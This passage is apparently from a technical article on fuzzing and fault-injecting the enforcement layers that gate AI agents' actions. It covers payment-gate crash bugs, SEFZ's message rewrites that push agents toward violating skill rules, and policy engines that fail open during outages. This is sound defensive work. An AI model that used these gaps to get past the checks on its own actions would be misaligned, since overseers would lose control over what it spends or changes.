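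The frequency of each operation also matters. If every step has a 10% chance of turning on the kill switch and no operation turns it off, an average of only nine operations run before the switch goes on. The rest of a 200-operation run then tests little except refusals. The generator should either turn the switch off again or turn it on rarely. Policy changes that remove all permissions cause the same problem.

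Two studies suggest that the extra effort is worthwhile. Four in five of the reported bugs in the protocol software that Ba and colleagues examined depended on state. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agent applications, and about 83% of the vulnerabilities required several tool calls. Neither study tested enforcement layers. *ChainFuzzer* was also designed to look for vulnerabilities that span several tools, so its percentage probably overstates how common they are.

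### Searching near the boundary with a language model

When the rules depend on the meaning of ordinary language, a fuzzer can use a language model to write the mutations. *No Attack Required* (May 2026) does this with a tool called SEFZ, which tests rules written into agent skills, such as a rule to ask the user before unlocking a door. The agent's own model has to follow these rules, but SEFZ's search method could also work for an enforcement layer.

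SEFZ starts with a plausible user request and uses a language model to rewrite one message in one of 16 ways. Some rewrites make the user's consent vaguer, some add claims of urgency or authority, and others describe the forbidden action in different words or use a value close to a limit. For rules with a narrow boundary, SEFZ records which messages the agent accepted and rejected, and the model uses this record to write a message that falls between them. SEFZ also makes more frequent use of the kinds of rewrite that have brought the agent closest to a violation.

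SEFZ's oracle works on a trace, which is a graph of the agent's tool calls, the resources it used and any confirmations it requested. Each safety rule becomes a forbidden path through the graph. If the rule is that deletions need confirmation, the forbidden path runs from the user's request to a deletion without passing through a confirmation. A trace scores one third if it contains the start of such a path, two thirds if it also contains the end, and one if a forbidden path connects them. SEFZ uses this score to choose which near misses to pursue. The graph search is deterministic, but a language model helps label the events, so a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict.

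The researchers selected 402 skills from a marketplace of 13,433, choosing only those with explicit safety rules, sensitive resources and the ability to change something. SEFZ reported violations in 120 of them (29.9%). The researchers consider the violations in 26 skills previously unknown and relevant to security, and maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed three of these when the paper was submitted. Testing took an average of 11 minutes per skill, or about 74 hours in total if run sequentially. The paper does not report model usage or monetary cost.

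It also doesn't give a false-positive rate. The researchers say they saw very few errors caused by labels that were too broad or too narrow. But SEFZ runs each input three times and merges the traces, so a merged trace could contain a forbidden path that did not occur in any single run. For this reason, and because so few of the 120 violations have outside confirmation, they are better treated as reported than as confirmed.

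The language model seems to contribute to the search. On a sample of 50 skills, the full version of SEFZ found violations in 17, compared with 8 for a version that rewrote the messages with fixed templates.

A fuzzer can find an enforcement layer's numeric limit by binary search, without a language model. If the payment gate accepts $0 and refuses $200, the fuzzer can try $100, then keep testing the midpoint of the range that still contains the limit. Fifteen requests locate the limit to the nearest cent, provided that each goes to a fresh copy of the gate with nothing spent. A language model is more useful for testing a layer that judges text, because no simple calculation gives a message halfway between an accepted one and a refused one.

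### When the layer's verdict is random

If the layer uses a language model, it may refuse a request once and allow the same request a minute later, so a single refusal is weak evidence that it reliably blocks that request. Suppose the layer wrongly allows a certain request 10% of the time, independently on each try. Three tries reveal the failure with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and reaching 95% takes 29 tries.

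The halving method also becomes unreliable, because one unlucky verdict can send it into the wrong half. There may be no sharp boundary, only a range of requests over which approval becomes less likely. The fuzzer has to send each request several times to estimate how often the layer allows it, which leaves less time for trying different requests. If the aim is to find one failure, it is usually better to spread the runs over many requests and repeat only the suspicious ones.

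Reproducing a failure also takes more care, because the fuzzer's seed does not control the model's random choices. The tester can save the layer's verdicts during the run and replay them through a stub, so that the code around the model receives the same verdicts. This works for the original sequence, but shrinking changes the sequence, and the model might have returned different verdicts for the shorter one. The shrinker must therefore query the model again, more than once, after each cut. If the failure occurs in only 10% of runs, a single rerun after removing an irrelevant operation will pass nine times out of ten, and the shrinker will then wrongly keep the operation.

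## Injecting crashes, delays and other faults

The fuzzer uses a generator to vary what the agent asks for and a fault injector to vary what goes wrong while the enforcement layer handles the request. The injector works at fault points, the places in a run where the fuzzer can make something fail. Most are where the layer depends on something outside its own code, such as the network, the disk or the clock.

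### Faults and the right response to each

| Fault | Fail-closed response | Fail-open mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The layer is unreachable | The caller blocks the action | The caller runs the tool because nothing refused it |
| The reply is late or unparseable | The caller counts it as a refusal and ignores an "allow" that arrives later | The caller reads a missing verdict as "allow", or acts on an old one |
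| The copy of the policy is stale | The layer refuses once the copy passes a set age | The layer keeps using the copy, so a revoked permission still works |
| The log is unwritable | The layer refuses any action it cannot record | The action goes ahead and the entry disappears |
| The clock moves | The layer refuses time-dependent actions until a second time source agrees | An expired approval becomes valid again, or a new day's budget starts early |
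| A message arrives twice | The layer acts on one copy only | The tool runs twice |
| The process restarts midway | The layer counts an unfinished action as if it had happened | The layer forgets the action |

AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* lists how a small open-source gateway responds to faults. If the gateway's database returns an error, the gateway sends its caller a general server error, which the client library turns into a refusal. The gateway and the library both have to work, so testing the gateway alone would not show whether the tool ran. If the gateway cannot parse its policy file, it does not start.

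When the audit queue is full, the gateway refuses only high-risk actions and actions that change something, so low-risk reads continue. A tester who used the invariant "no action without a record" would report these reads as false violations, and should apply it only to actions that the gateway promises to refuse.

The guide claims a test for every row of its table. The tests it names cover matters such as expired and reused approvals, but none covers database errors, unreadable policy files or a full audit queue, which are the rows that most need an injected fault.

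Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design decision record for its Agent Governance Toolkit, accepts that when a layer fails closed, a policy mistake such as an invalid search pattern will block legitimate actions until someone fixes it. It argues that people quickly notice wrongly blocked actions but can miss wrongly allowed ones. If the layer failed open instead, an attacker who can trigger errors could also bypass every rule.

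### Reserving the money before paying

The payment gate can overspend if it crashes after making a payment but before recording it. The version below reserves the amount before paying. Each request has a unique id, and "recorded" is the total of all reserved and settled payments.

```
request(id, amount):
    in one indivisible step:
        if kill_switch is on: refuse
        if id is already on record: refuse
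        if amount is not a finite positive number: refuse
        if recorded + amount > 100: refuse
        save recorded + amount, and mark id "reserved"
    result <- pay(id, amount)
    if result is "accepted": mark id "settled"
    if result is "rejected": in one step, save recorded - amount
                             and mark id "rejected"
    otherwise: leave id "reserved"
```

Suppose nothing has been spent and the agent requests $60. The table compares the two gates after a crash at each point.

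| Crash point | Original gate's record | Actually paid | Repaired gate's record | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate saves anything | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Just before the payment | $0 | $0 | $60 | $0 |
| After the payment, before the last write | $0 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| After the last write | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The original gate is unsafe in the third row, where its record is lower than the amount paid. The repaired gate's record is never too low. It raises the recorded total R before any money moves, and lowers it only when the payment service has definitely rejected the payment. The amount paid, P, therefore never exceeds R, and the check keeps R within the limit:

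P ≤ R ≤ 100.

In the second row, a crash leaves $60 reserved but unspent. The agent can spend only $40 more until someone clears the reservation, so the crash reduces availability but does not let the agent exceed the limit.

Automatically clearing old reservations after, say, an hour is unsafe because the gate's records are identical in the second and third rows, so they don't show whether the payment went through. If it did, releasing the reservation brings back the original failure, and the agent can spend another $60. The gate could instead query the payment service about the id, but a response of "unknown" is not enough, because the payment request may still be on its way. The gate can safely release the money only if the service also guarantees that it will reject that id from then on.

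The inequality depends on two other conditions. The payment service must pay each id at most once, or a duplicated message could cost $120. The saved reservation must also survive the crash. Killing the gate's process tests this only partly, because data the gate has handed to the operating system usually survives a killed process but may not survive a power failure. A simulated disk can test for power failures by discarding every write that the gate has not forced to permanent storage.

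The repair does not close the kill switch's gap, since an operator can still turn on the switch between the reservation and the payment.

### Random timing and enumeration

The simplest way to schedule a crash is to kill the process at a random moment. This needs no change to the layer's code, but it takes many runs when the dangerous moment is short. Suppose a run of the original gate lasts one second and contains one payment, with a millisecond between the payment and the write. A random kill has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in that gap, so about 3,000 runs are needed for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

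Enumeration tries every fault point in turn:

```
run the test once without faults and count the fault points, n
for k from 1 to n:
    restore the starting state
    repeat the run, crashing at fault point k
    restart the layer and send more requests
    check the invariants throughout
```

Testing one payment through the repaired gate this way takes four runs, one for each row of the table. The extra requests after the restart matter because a single $60 payment is within the limit, so the original gate's crash does no visible harm until the next payment.

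Enumeration works only if the repeated run reaches the same fault points in the same order. If the layer uses several threads, the fifth disk write in one run may be the sixth in the next.

### Deterministic simulation

Deterministic simulation removes this variation by running the whole system inside a simulator whose random choices all come from one seed. The method comes from FoundationDB, a database that spreads its data across many machines. According to pierrez, all of the cluster's servers and clients run in a single thread, with a simulated network, disk and clock. The seed even determines which task runs next. *Testing distributed systems w/ deterministic simulation*, by tinfoil-knight, summarizes a 2014 talk in which the developers said they built the simulation first and had no real database for a couple of years. They later completed the database by connecting the simulated program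 to real networks and disks.

The main benefit is that developers can replay a failure to find its cause. A first-hand account quoted by Willison (2024) describes rerunning a failing simulation as often as necessary, with the same events in the same order, while adding logging. Replaying a failure in TigerBeetle, another database, requires both the seed and the exact version of the code, because a code change can alter how many random numbers the program draws. The old seed then leads to a different run.

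Eaton (2024) gives a small example that tests a routine for retrying failed operations. The operation fails at random half the time. The clock is a variable that the test advances by one millisecond per step, so an hour of simulated waiting takes very little real time. A fuzzer can test an approval's expiry the same way, by moving the clock past the deadline and then presenting the approval.

Controlling the order of tasks also makes overlaps easy to find. Suppose two $60 requests reach the original gate together, and the simulator tosses a fair coin to choose which request moves next. In the two safe orderings, the first three tosses all favor the same request, which happens with probability

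2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4,

so three runs in four overspend. The chance that ten different seeds all miss the failure is about one in a million.

FoundationDB's developers increased the odds further with code that runs only in simulation. *Simulation testing* shows a macro called BUGGIFY, which randomly activates rare behavior, such as a pause of up to ten seconds, at places the programmer has marked. A developer could put a BUGGIFY pause between the gate's payment and its final write.

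Every source of variation must go through the simulator, which is difficult to ensure. S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* lists four sources: execution order, random numbers, time, and input and output. An enforcement layer that reads the real clock in even one place can behave differently on replay. SurrealDB derives a separate random stream for each simulated machine from the main seed, so an extra random choice on one machine need not change the choices on the others.

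Designing a layer this way from the start is usually easier than converting one later. The simulation also removes part of a safety kernel's protection, because the kernel and its callers share one process. The tester still has to check their separation on the real system. As Eaton points out, someone still has to write the workload, so a simulator does not replace the request generator.

### How combinations grow

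With 50 fault points, there are 50 ways to inject a single fault. The number of pairs is

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225,

and there are 19,600 sets of three. At one second per run, the single faults take under a minute, the pairs about 20 minutes and the sets of three about five and a half hours. These totals assume one kind of fault at each point. If every point can crash, stall or return an error, the 1,225 pairs become 11,025.

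A run of 200 operations with five fault points each has 1,000 points and 499,500 pairs, which would take nearly six days to test. Random selection is more practical for sequences this long, but it tests some pairs repeatedly before reaching others. Making 1,225 random draws from the 1,225 pairs leaves about 37% of them untested, and covering them all takes about 9,400 draws on average. It therefore makes sense to enumerate all single faults, enumerate pairs for short sequences, and use random combinations for long ones.

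Two faults can cause a failure together even when each is harmless alone. Suppose that after a restart, the repaired gate asks the payment service about any unfinished payment, and the recovery code wrongly treats a timeout as "not paid". After a crash alone, the service answers correctly and the gate keeps the reservation. If the service is slow but the gate hasn't crashed, the recovery code doesn't run. But if the gate crashes just after a payment and the service then times out during recovery, the gate releases the reservation even though the money has been spent. Testers should prioritize pairs like this one, in which the second fault occurs while the layer is recovering from the first.

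### Microsoft's chaos tutorial

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source enforcement layer with a tutorial on chaos testing. The toolkit has changed quickly since its release in April 2026, and Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* reports that version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five. The site menu beside Microsoft's *Changelog* still listed the tutorial in June. The details below describe the tutorial as of late April.

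In the delay test, a simulated tool sleeps for a tenth of a second before asking the policy engine for a decision. In the error test, the tool asks the engine first and, if the engine allows the call, returns a made-up timeout, connection error or rate-limit error 30% of the time. Neither test disturbs the engine, because it receives the same requests in the same order as it would without the delay and the errors.

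The scripts set no seed, so nobody can replay a particular pattern of errors. They also print their results without asserting that they are correct. The tutorial suggests adding the scripts to the automatic checks that run on each code change, but those checks normally fail only when a script exits with an error, so a script that prints "Budget respected: False" and finishes normally would pass.

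The tutorial's policy file might not work as intended with an engine that follows Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification dated May. The draft puts a policy's rules and default action at the top level of the file and requires the engine to ignore fields it does not recognize. The tutorial's file puts them one level down, under a field called "spec". An engine that followed the draft exactly would find no rules and use the standard default, which allows everything, including the file deletion that the tutorial's policy forbids.

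The budget test has a similar problem. The draft's steps for evaluating a policy do not count calls. A separate component does that, and the tutorial's script never uses it. Under the draft's rules, all 30 calls would go through despite the limit of 20. The April engine may have behaved differently, since the draft was written later, and an assertion in each script would have shown what the engine did.

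### A fault worth injecting

The same specification has inconsistent rules for service errors, which a better test could target. The engine can consult an outside policy service when none of its own rules matches. One section of the draft requires a refusal if communication with that service fails. Another requires the engine to skip any service that returns an error and to apply the default action if they all do. Since the standard default is "allow", the engine could allow actions during an outage.

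*ADR 0013* also requires the engine to refuse a request when consulting an outside service produces an error, and it forbids any setting that would make the engine fail open. The two sections might be compatible if one concerns a crash in the connecting code and the other an error message returned normally, but an attacker could exploit failing open in either case. A tester can check the behavior by making the outside service time out, sending a request that no rule matches, and asserting that the engine refuses it. The tester should repeat this with an error reply, an unparseable reply and a dropped connection, because each may take a different path through the code.

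Tests should also cover damaged requests. Under the draft, a condition on a missing field counts as false. If a fault removes the token count from a request, a rule that denies requests above 4,096 tokens no longer matches, and the default action may allow the request.

### The toolkit's other tests

The toolkit also includes a general chaos engine, specified in Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025). The faults it injects include delays, errors, timeouts and simulated attacks, and each targets a tool, an agent or a provider. An experiment passes if the agent's success rate under faults is at least 90% of its normal rate.

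That is a poor pass mark for an enforcement layer because a layer can pass by failing open. Suppose an agent normally completes 98% of its tasks, and an outage stops the layer from checking a fifth of them. A fail-closed layer blocks that fifth, so the success rate drops to 78.4%, which is 80% of normal, and the experiment fails. A fail-open layer lets the unchecked tasks through, so the success rate stays at 98% and the experiment passes. In the example in Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, the user also enters both success rates by hand.

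The same page has an example of a spending guard that checks the estimated cost before a task and records the actual cost afterwards. The original payment gate uses the same order, and the example shows no reservation between the two steps. A crash between the two calls would be a good fault to inject.

The toolkit's fuzzing is separate from this. A mirrored copy of the project's README, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists seven fuzz targets, small programs that pass generated input to a piece of code. They cover policy, injection, the sandbox, trust and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Unlike the tutorial, they can test the engine's own code with unexpected input. But a fuzz target crashes and restarts the engine only if its author programs it to, and the README's short list mentions no faults of that kind.

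The conformance tests check the toolkit against its written specifications. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* describes nine test files, one per specification, and three levels of compliance. The lowest level has six requirements, including failing closed, which means that an error during evaluation must lead to refusal and a log entry. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary of version 3.7.0, counts 992 such tests across ten specifications, including 68 for the policy engine. These tests probably provide more evidence about the engine than the chaos tutorial does, because each is tied to a stated rule. But an engine that refuses correctly on every evaluation error could still lose its spending record in a crash.

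The documents also list different verdicts for the engine. The conformance page has allow, deny, modify, step up and defer, while the draft specification has allow, deny, audit and block. A caller written for one list may receive a verdict that appears only in the other, so a fuzzer should send the caller unrecognized verdicts and check that it refuses the action.

Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes the policy layer intended for version 5.0 as a component that keeps no state between calls. The calling program has to supply everything relevant each time, presumably including the amount already spent. Only the calling program could then lose that total in a crash. It could also bring back the overlap failure by sending the same outdated total with two simultaneous requests. A fuzzer would therefore have to inject its crashes and delays into the calling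 program.

### Bernstein's fault commands

Bernstein, a program that coordinates several coding agents, has commands for injecting faults. An operator runs them by hand, one at a time, and watches how the system recovers. Bernstein's *Chaos engineering* describes the commands as "not a security fuzzer". One command stops a running agent, and another deletes a file the agent may need. The commands for a full disk and a rate limit only write a marker file, which the rest of the program is supposed to check. The command for running out of memory only adds a log entry.

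The documentation is more precise than Microsoft's tutorial about what should happen after an operator stops an agent. The interrupted run must not save any code changes, and the restarted task must save its changes only once. The payment gate has a similar problem, since a careless restart could do the same work twice. A fuzzer could assert both requirements and stop the agent at every fault point to test them.

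The test would also need to stop the gate without warning. Bernstein sends a termination signal that gives the agent time to finish writing its data. A gate that received this signal might save the new total before exiting, so the test would miss the crash that makes it overspend.

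## Deciding whether a run broke a safety rule

A fuzzer can crash the payment gate at a moment that leads to overspending and still report that the run passed, because the overspending looks like ordinary work. The gate restarts, accepts another request, calls the payment service and returns "paid". No process dies after the restart, and no error appears in the log. Miller's original test failed a program only if it crashed or hung, so it would pass this gate. An enforcement layer's worst failure is allowing an action it should have refused, so the oracle needs an exact definition of those actions.

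### Invariants over the actual payments

In a test, the simulated payment service's record is the best evidence of what the gate paid. The service runs outside the gate, so its record survives when the gate crashes. The service adds an entry as soon as it accepts a payment, even if its reply never arrives. If the record lists n payments, and payment i has an id dᵢ, an amount aᵢ in cents and a time tᵢ, the gate's rules can be written as formulas.

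| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Spending never exceeds $100 | a₁ + … + aₖ ≤ 10,000 for every k from 1 to n |
| Every payment is a real amount | aᵢ is a whole number greater than 0 |
| The gate pays each request once | dᵢ ≠ dⱼ whenever i ≠ j |
| The kill switch stops payments | No tᵢ falls in a period when the switch is on |

The spending formula checks the running total at every k because a negative payment can hide an earlier violation. Payments of $60, $60 and −$50 end at $70 but reach $120, over the $100 limit, after the second payment. Using whole cents avoids rounding errors and protects the oracle from NaN. If the oracle added floating-point dollars and reported a violation when the total was greater than 100, a single NaN in the record would stop it from reporting violations for the rest of the run, just as it disables the gate's own check.

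For the kill switch, the tester has to decide whether tᵢ is the moment the gate sends the payment or the moment the service accepts it. If an operator turns on the switch while a payment is in transit, the gate breaks the rule only under the second definition. The repaired gate's remaining kill-switch gap is a violation under both definitions.

Checking the gate's stored total instead is easy but can be unreliable. The table shows what the original gate's total R and the amount actually paid P would be after each of its three known failures, assuming the service pays nothing for the NaN request.

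| Failure | R | P | R > 100? | P > 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 with a crash after the payment, then $60 | $60 | $120 | No | Yes |
| Two overlapping requests for $60 | $60 | $120 | No | Yes |
| NaN, then $150 | NaN | $150 | No | Yes |

An oracle that checks R misses all three. The gate already blocks any request that would visibly take R above 100, so the oracle only repeats the gate's check. Canedo's property-based tests had a similar weakness when they took their expected values from the code under test.

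R is more useful when compared with P. After the first $60 payment and the crash, P is 60 and R is 0, so the invariant P ≤ R has failed and the fuzzer doesn't need a second payment to expose the bug. But the original gate also breaks this invariant briefly during every normal payment, because it pays before it updates R. The tester should therefore check the invariant only when no request is in progress, unless the gate is designed to maintain it at all times, as the repaired gate is.

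### Passing by refusing everything

A gate that refuses every request satisfies all four formulas vacuously, because its payment record is empty. To rule this out, the test also needs actions that the gate must allow. In a run without faults, the gate must pay any new request for a valid amount a if the kill switch is off and P + a ≤ 100.

Faults make this requirement harder to state. If the repaired gate crashes just before making a $60 payment, it keeps $60 reserved and correctly refuses a further $50. The oracle could require payment only when R + a ≤ 100, but then a gate that set R to 100 after every crash could refuse all later payments and still pass. The oracle therefore also checks that, once the faults have stopped and an operator has cleared the leftover reservations, the gate again pays anything that fits within P + a ≤ 100.

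Checking a safety invariant can miss a wrongly refused action. In an example from *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the Amazon Web Services documentation, the stated requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The safety invariant still holds because no refund above $500 goes through. Only a test that requires a $500 refund to succeed would find the mistake.

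Some vacuous policies can be detected without running any requests. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an analysis tool that flags policies that can never allow anything, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers. The $500 policy would pass that check because it allows smaller refunds.

Tests can also be vacuous because of their inputs. In a typical run of their main policy generator for Cedar, Disselkoen and colleagues found that 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false", so about a third of the tests exercised very little. They added a generator that builds expressions of every type, which reduced the share to 9.7%. In *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) go further and prove how often, at minimum, their generators produce certain kinds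 of input. One of their Cedar generators produces a schema with more than one valid combination of user type, action and resource type at least 27% of the time, if its settings allow such schemas.

For the payment gate, it is probably enough for the fuzzer to count how many requests the gate paid and how many it refused for each reason. If the gate never refused a request for exceeding the limit, the campaign did not test the limit.

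### Comparing Cedar with a formal model

One formula can express the payment limit, but a policy language has too many features for a short list of formulas to determine every decision. Differential testing gets the expected answer from a second implementation instead. The fuzzer gives both implementations the same input and reports any disagreement.

Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, is the best-documented case close to agent enforcement. The production code is in Rust, and the developers also wrote a simpler model of it in Lean, a language in which they can prove theorems about their code. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693, although the latter includes a parser that has no model. The developers proved, for example, that the model refuses a request whenever a prohibition applies to it. A fuzzer then compares the model's outputs with those of the production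 code. The model is fast enough for millions of comparisons. Its median time per authorization decision is 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust code.

The 21 bugs that fuzzing found came from two kinds of test, and the proofs found four more.

| Method | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Comparing the Rust and Lean authorizers, which decide requests | 6 |
| Comparing the Rust and Lean validators, which check policies before use | 4 |
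| Testing that a policy survives printing and parsing unchanged | 8 |
| Testing that policies accepted by the validator cause no type errors | 3 |
| Proving theorems about the Lean validator | 4 |

A disagreement shows only that the two versions differ, so not all ten bugs found by comparison are ways around a policy. In one case, the Lean model was wrong because it rejected a valid network address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a string in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it confused users. Two of the ten disagreements were only differences in function names.

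Proof and testing caught different problems. Proof found four bugs, including one that made the validator run forever on inputs so rare that the fuzzer never generated one. But the proofs apply only to the model, so they could not reveal the octal-number bug in the Rust code.

Ng and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the Cedar team still tests the language this way. The generator requires the most work, and took about six months to reach a working draft of some 5,400 lines.

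Cedar now also controls agents. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against Cedar policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes using a language model to turn an agent's written instructions into Cedar policies enforced at runtime. According to AWS, Cedar excludes loops and stateful operations. A policy can limit a single refund but cannot keep a running total, so a daily limit needs another component to store the amount spent. Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model does not test how that component handles overlapping requests or crashes.

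### Comparing two proof checkers

A second case comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Users can load small programs into it after a verifier has checked that they are safe, but the verifier sometimes rejects safe programs because its analysis is imprecise. A research system called BCF therefore lets the user supply a proof, called a certificate, which a checker inside the kernel accepts or rejects. This checker does much the same job as an enforcement layer, since wrongly accepting a certificate can let an unsafe program run.

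*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) presents a replacement for BCF's checker and proves that it accepts only valid certificates. The researchers compared the two checkers on about 64 million mutated certificates, in four 30-minute campaigns. The fuzzer started from about 1,700 existing certificates and replaced terms, proof steps and references between steps. For each certificate, the test recorded crashes, memory errors and runs longer than ten seconds, and compared the checkers step by step. If BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF's checker was wrong or the step was valid but outside Keel's rules, so the researchers read each of these steps by hand to find out which.

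The researchers found 13 bugs in BCF's checker. Fuzzing found five, including two that no other method found, and it found two more that the researchers already knew about. Three of the five could crash the checker. The other two made it accept false steps while running normally, so a fuzzer that only looked for crashes would have missed them. In one of these, a rule reordered the parts of a concatenated bit string as if their order did not matter.

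The researchers found the remaining six bugs while writing the formal specification and comparing BCF's code with it. One let a certificate state any equation without a check. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory on the 64 million certificates. Its proof rules out these failures but assumes that the compiled code behaves like the researchers' model of it, an assumption the fuzzing tested.

Cai and colleagues also checked for vacuous passes. Of 1,891 existing certificates, Keel accepted all 1,522 that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker rejected.

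### When both implementations are wrong

If the only possible verdicts are "allow" and "refuse", two implementations that are both wrong about a request must agree. For example, if a tester writes a second payment gate that reuses the check `spent + amount > 100`, both gates will allow an amount of NaN, so comparing them won't reveal the bug.

The comparison therefore catches only the mistakes that the two implementations don't share. If each gives a wrong verdict on 1% of requests and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of requests, and the comparison catches 99% of each one's errors. If all the errors come from one shared mistake, it catches none. A port, such as Dobrin and Chmiel's from Python to Rust, can share mistakes with the original because it starts from the original.

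Keel's developers faced the same risk when they used a script to copy 151 rewrite rules from BCF. One of the rules simplifies the comparison y·a < x·a by removing the multiplication. It replaces the comparison with three conditions: y and x differ, a is not zero, and y < x is true exactly when a > 0 is true. This is correct for ordinary integers, but computers store integers in a fixed number of bits. With signed 8-bit numbers, take y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2. The product 64 × 2 is too large and wraps around to −128, so

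64 × 2 < 0 × 2

is true. But 64 < 0 is false while 2 > 0 is true, so the third condition fails and the replacement is false.

An attacker can use one false equation to prove anything. The researchers used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted for every safety condition. If Keel had used the rule as copied, both checkers would have accepted the certificate, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. The researchers found the problem when they tried to prove each rule correct and the proof for this one failed. After they added the missing condition to Keel, the two checkers gave different results, so fuzzing could detect the error.

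At least one side of a comparison needs an independent basis, such as a proof. For the payment gate, totaling the service's record is a good choice because the calculation uses none of the gate's code.

### Whether the fault took effect and mattered

A run that breaks no invariant is evidence about a fault only if the fault occurred and could have affected the outcome. If the fuzzer schedules a crash at fault point 12 but the run reaches only nine fault points, the crash never happens. A delay shorter than the gate's timeout doesn't test how the gate handles timeouts. The test should confirm each fault from its effects. After a crash, for example, the gate should have a new process ID. If the crash was meant to follow a payment, the service should have accepted a payment that the gate has not marked as settled.

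A later request must also depend on the damaged state. If the original gate crashes after paying $60 and the next request is for $30, the gate pays it with or without the crash. If the next request is for $60, the gate should refuse it but pays because of the crash. Repeating a run without the fault and comparing the gate's decisions shows whether the fault changed any of them.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this kind of check can change the interpretation of a test. The benchmark, published in October, tests agents rather than enforcement layers, in simulated retail and airline tasks. It gives an agent false information through a tool and records whether the agent relies on it. The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

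In one type of fault, the tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. The main analysis of this fault covers 141 runs, and the agent relied on the false report in 101 of them.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|
| Before first using the false information | 17 |
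| Only after first using it | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The 101 runs show that false reports often affect what agents do. Only 17 of those runs can support the stronger claim that agents rely on a false report even after seeing evidence against it. The order of events also depended on the agent's model and on details of the tool. In a separate comparison, the agent saw the evidence in time in 54 of 115 runs with a cue to reread the reservation, and in none without it.

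Suppose an operator revokes a permission while a fault stops the enforcement layer from receiving the new policy, so the layer keeps using a stale copy. The run tests how the layer handles a stale policy only if the agent tries to use the revoked permission before the update arrives. The tester should report how many runs met this condition, rather than how many runs had a delayed update.

An enforcement layer's records usually contain exact times, so ordinary code can establish the order of events. He and colleagues found this harder to automate for agents, whose reliance on a false report may appear only in the wording of a message. The most accurate automated method identified the exact step where the agent first relied on the false information in only 51% of the runs where human reviewers had located it. It also reported reliance in 16 of the 30 faulted runs it judged where the reviewers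 had found none.

### Shrinking and replaying a failure

Once the oracle reports a violation, the developer has to find its cause, and a run of 200 operations contains a lot of irrelevant detail. Shrinking usually tries to remove large blocks first and then smaller ones. Suppose this has already reduced a failing run of the original gate to eight entries:

```
1  request $12
2  request $150
3  turn kill switch on
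4  request $20
5  turn kill switch off
6  request $60, crash just after the service accepts
7  request $9, with a delayed reply
8  request $60
```

The gate refuses entries 2 and 4 and pays the other four requests, which total $141. The shrinker now tries blocks of four entries, then two, then one.

| Replay | Entries replayed | Actually paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | $129 | Still fails, so remove 1 to 4 |
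| 2 | 7, 8 | $69 | Passes, so restore 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | $60 | Passes, so restore 7 and 8 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 8 | $129 | Still fails, so remove 5 |
| 5 | 6, 8 | $120 | Still fails, so remove 7 |
| 6 | 6 | $60 | Passes, so restore 8 |
| 7 | 8 | $60 | Passes, so restore 6 |

Only two requests remain, the first with its crash. Working in whole dollars, the shrinker can then lower the first request from $60 to $41. The second has to stay at $60, because $41 + $59 is exactly the $100 limit. The final run pays $101, so the developer can see that the crash let the gate exceed its limit by one dollar.

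The shrinker has to replay the saved list of operations and faults. If it regenerated the run from the seed, removing one entry could change every later random choice. It should also check that the same invariant fails each time, since a shorter run might expose a different bug.

As with TigerBeetle, the seed reliably replays the original failure only on the same version of the code, and code changes can be frequent. Developers changed Cedar's generator in 39 of the 41 months after its release, according to Ng and colleagues. For a lasting regression test, which checks that a fixed bug does not return, the developer therefore writes out the shortened run:

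```
service <- simulated payment service with nothing paid
gate    <- new gate
gate.request("a", 41), crashing just after the service accepts
gate    <- restart from stored data
gate.request("b", 60)
assert service.total_paid <= 100
gate.request("c", 59)
assert service.total_paid = 100
```

The original gate fails the first assertion because it pays $101. The repaired gate still has $41 reserved after the crash, so it refuses the $60 request and pays the $59 one. The second assertion rules out a gate that refuses every request after a crash, which would pass the first assertion.

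Disselkoen and colleagues save a reduced set of the fuzzer's inputs with each version of Cedar and run them whenever the code changes. These tests have caught bugs in new features, including pattern matching, before developers submitted the code, so the team did not have to wait for the daily fuzzing run.

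## What zero violations say about the chance of failure

Dobrin and Chmiel sent their safety kernel 6,240 hostile requests and recorded no successful bypass. This result puts an upper limit on how often the kernel fails, but only if each request is an independent trial and the requests resemble those the kernel will receive in use. Even then, the kernel may still fail sometimes, because a rare failure can easily not occur in 6,240 requests.

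### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an enforcement layer makes a wrong decision on any one request with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets n requests right in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

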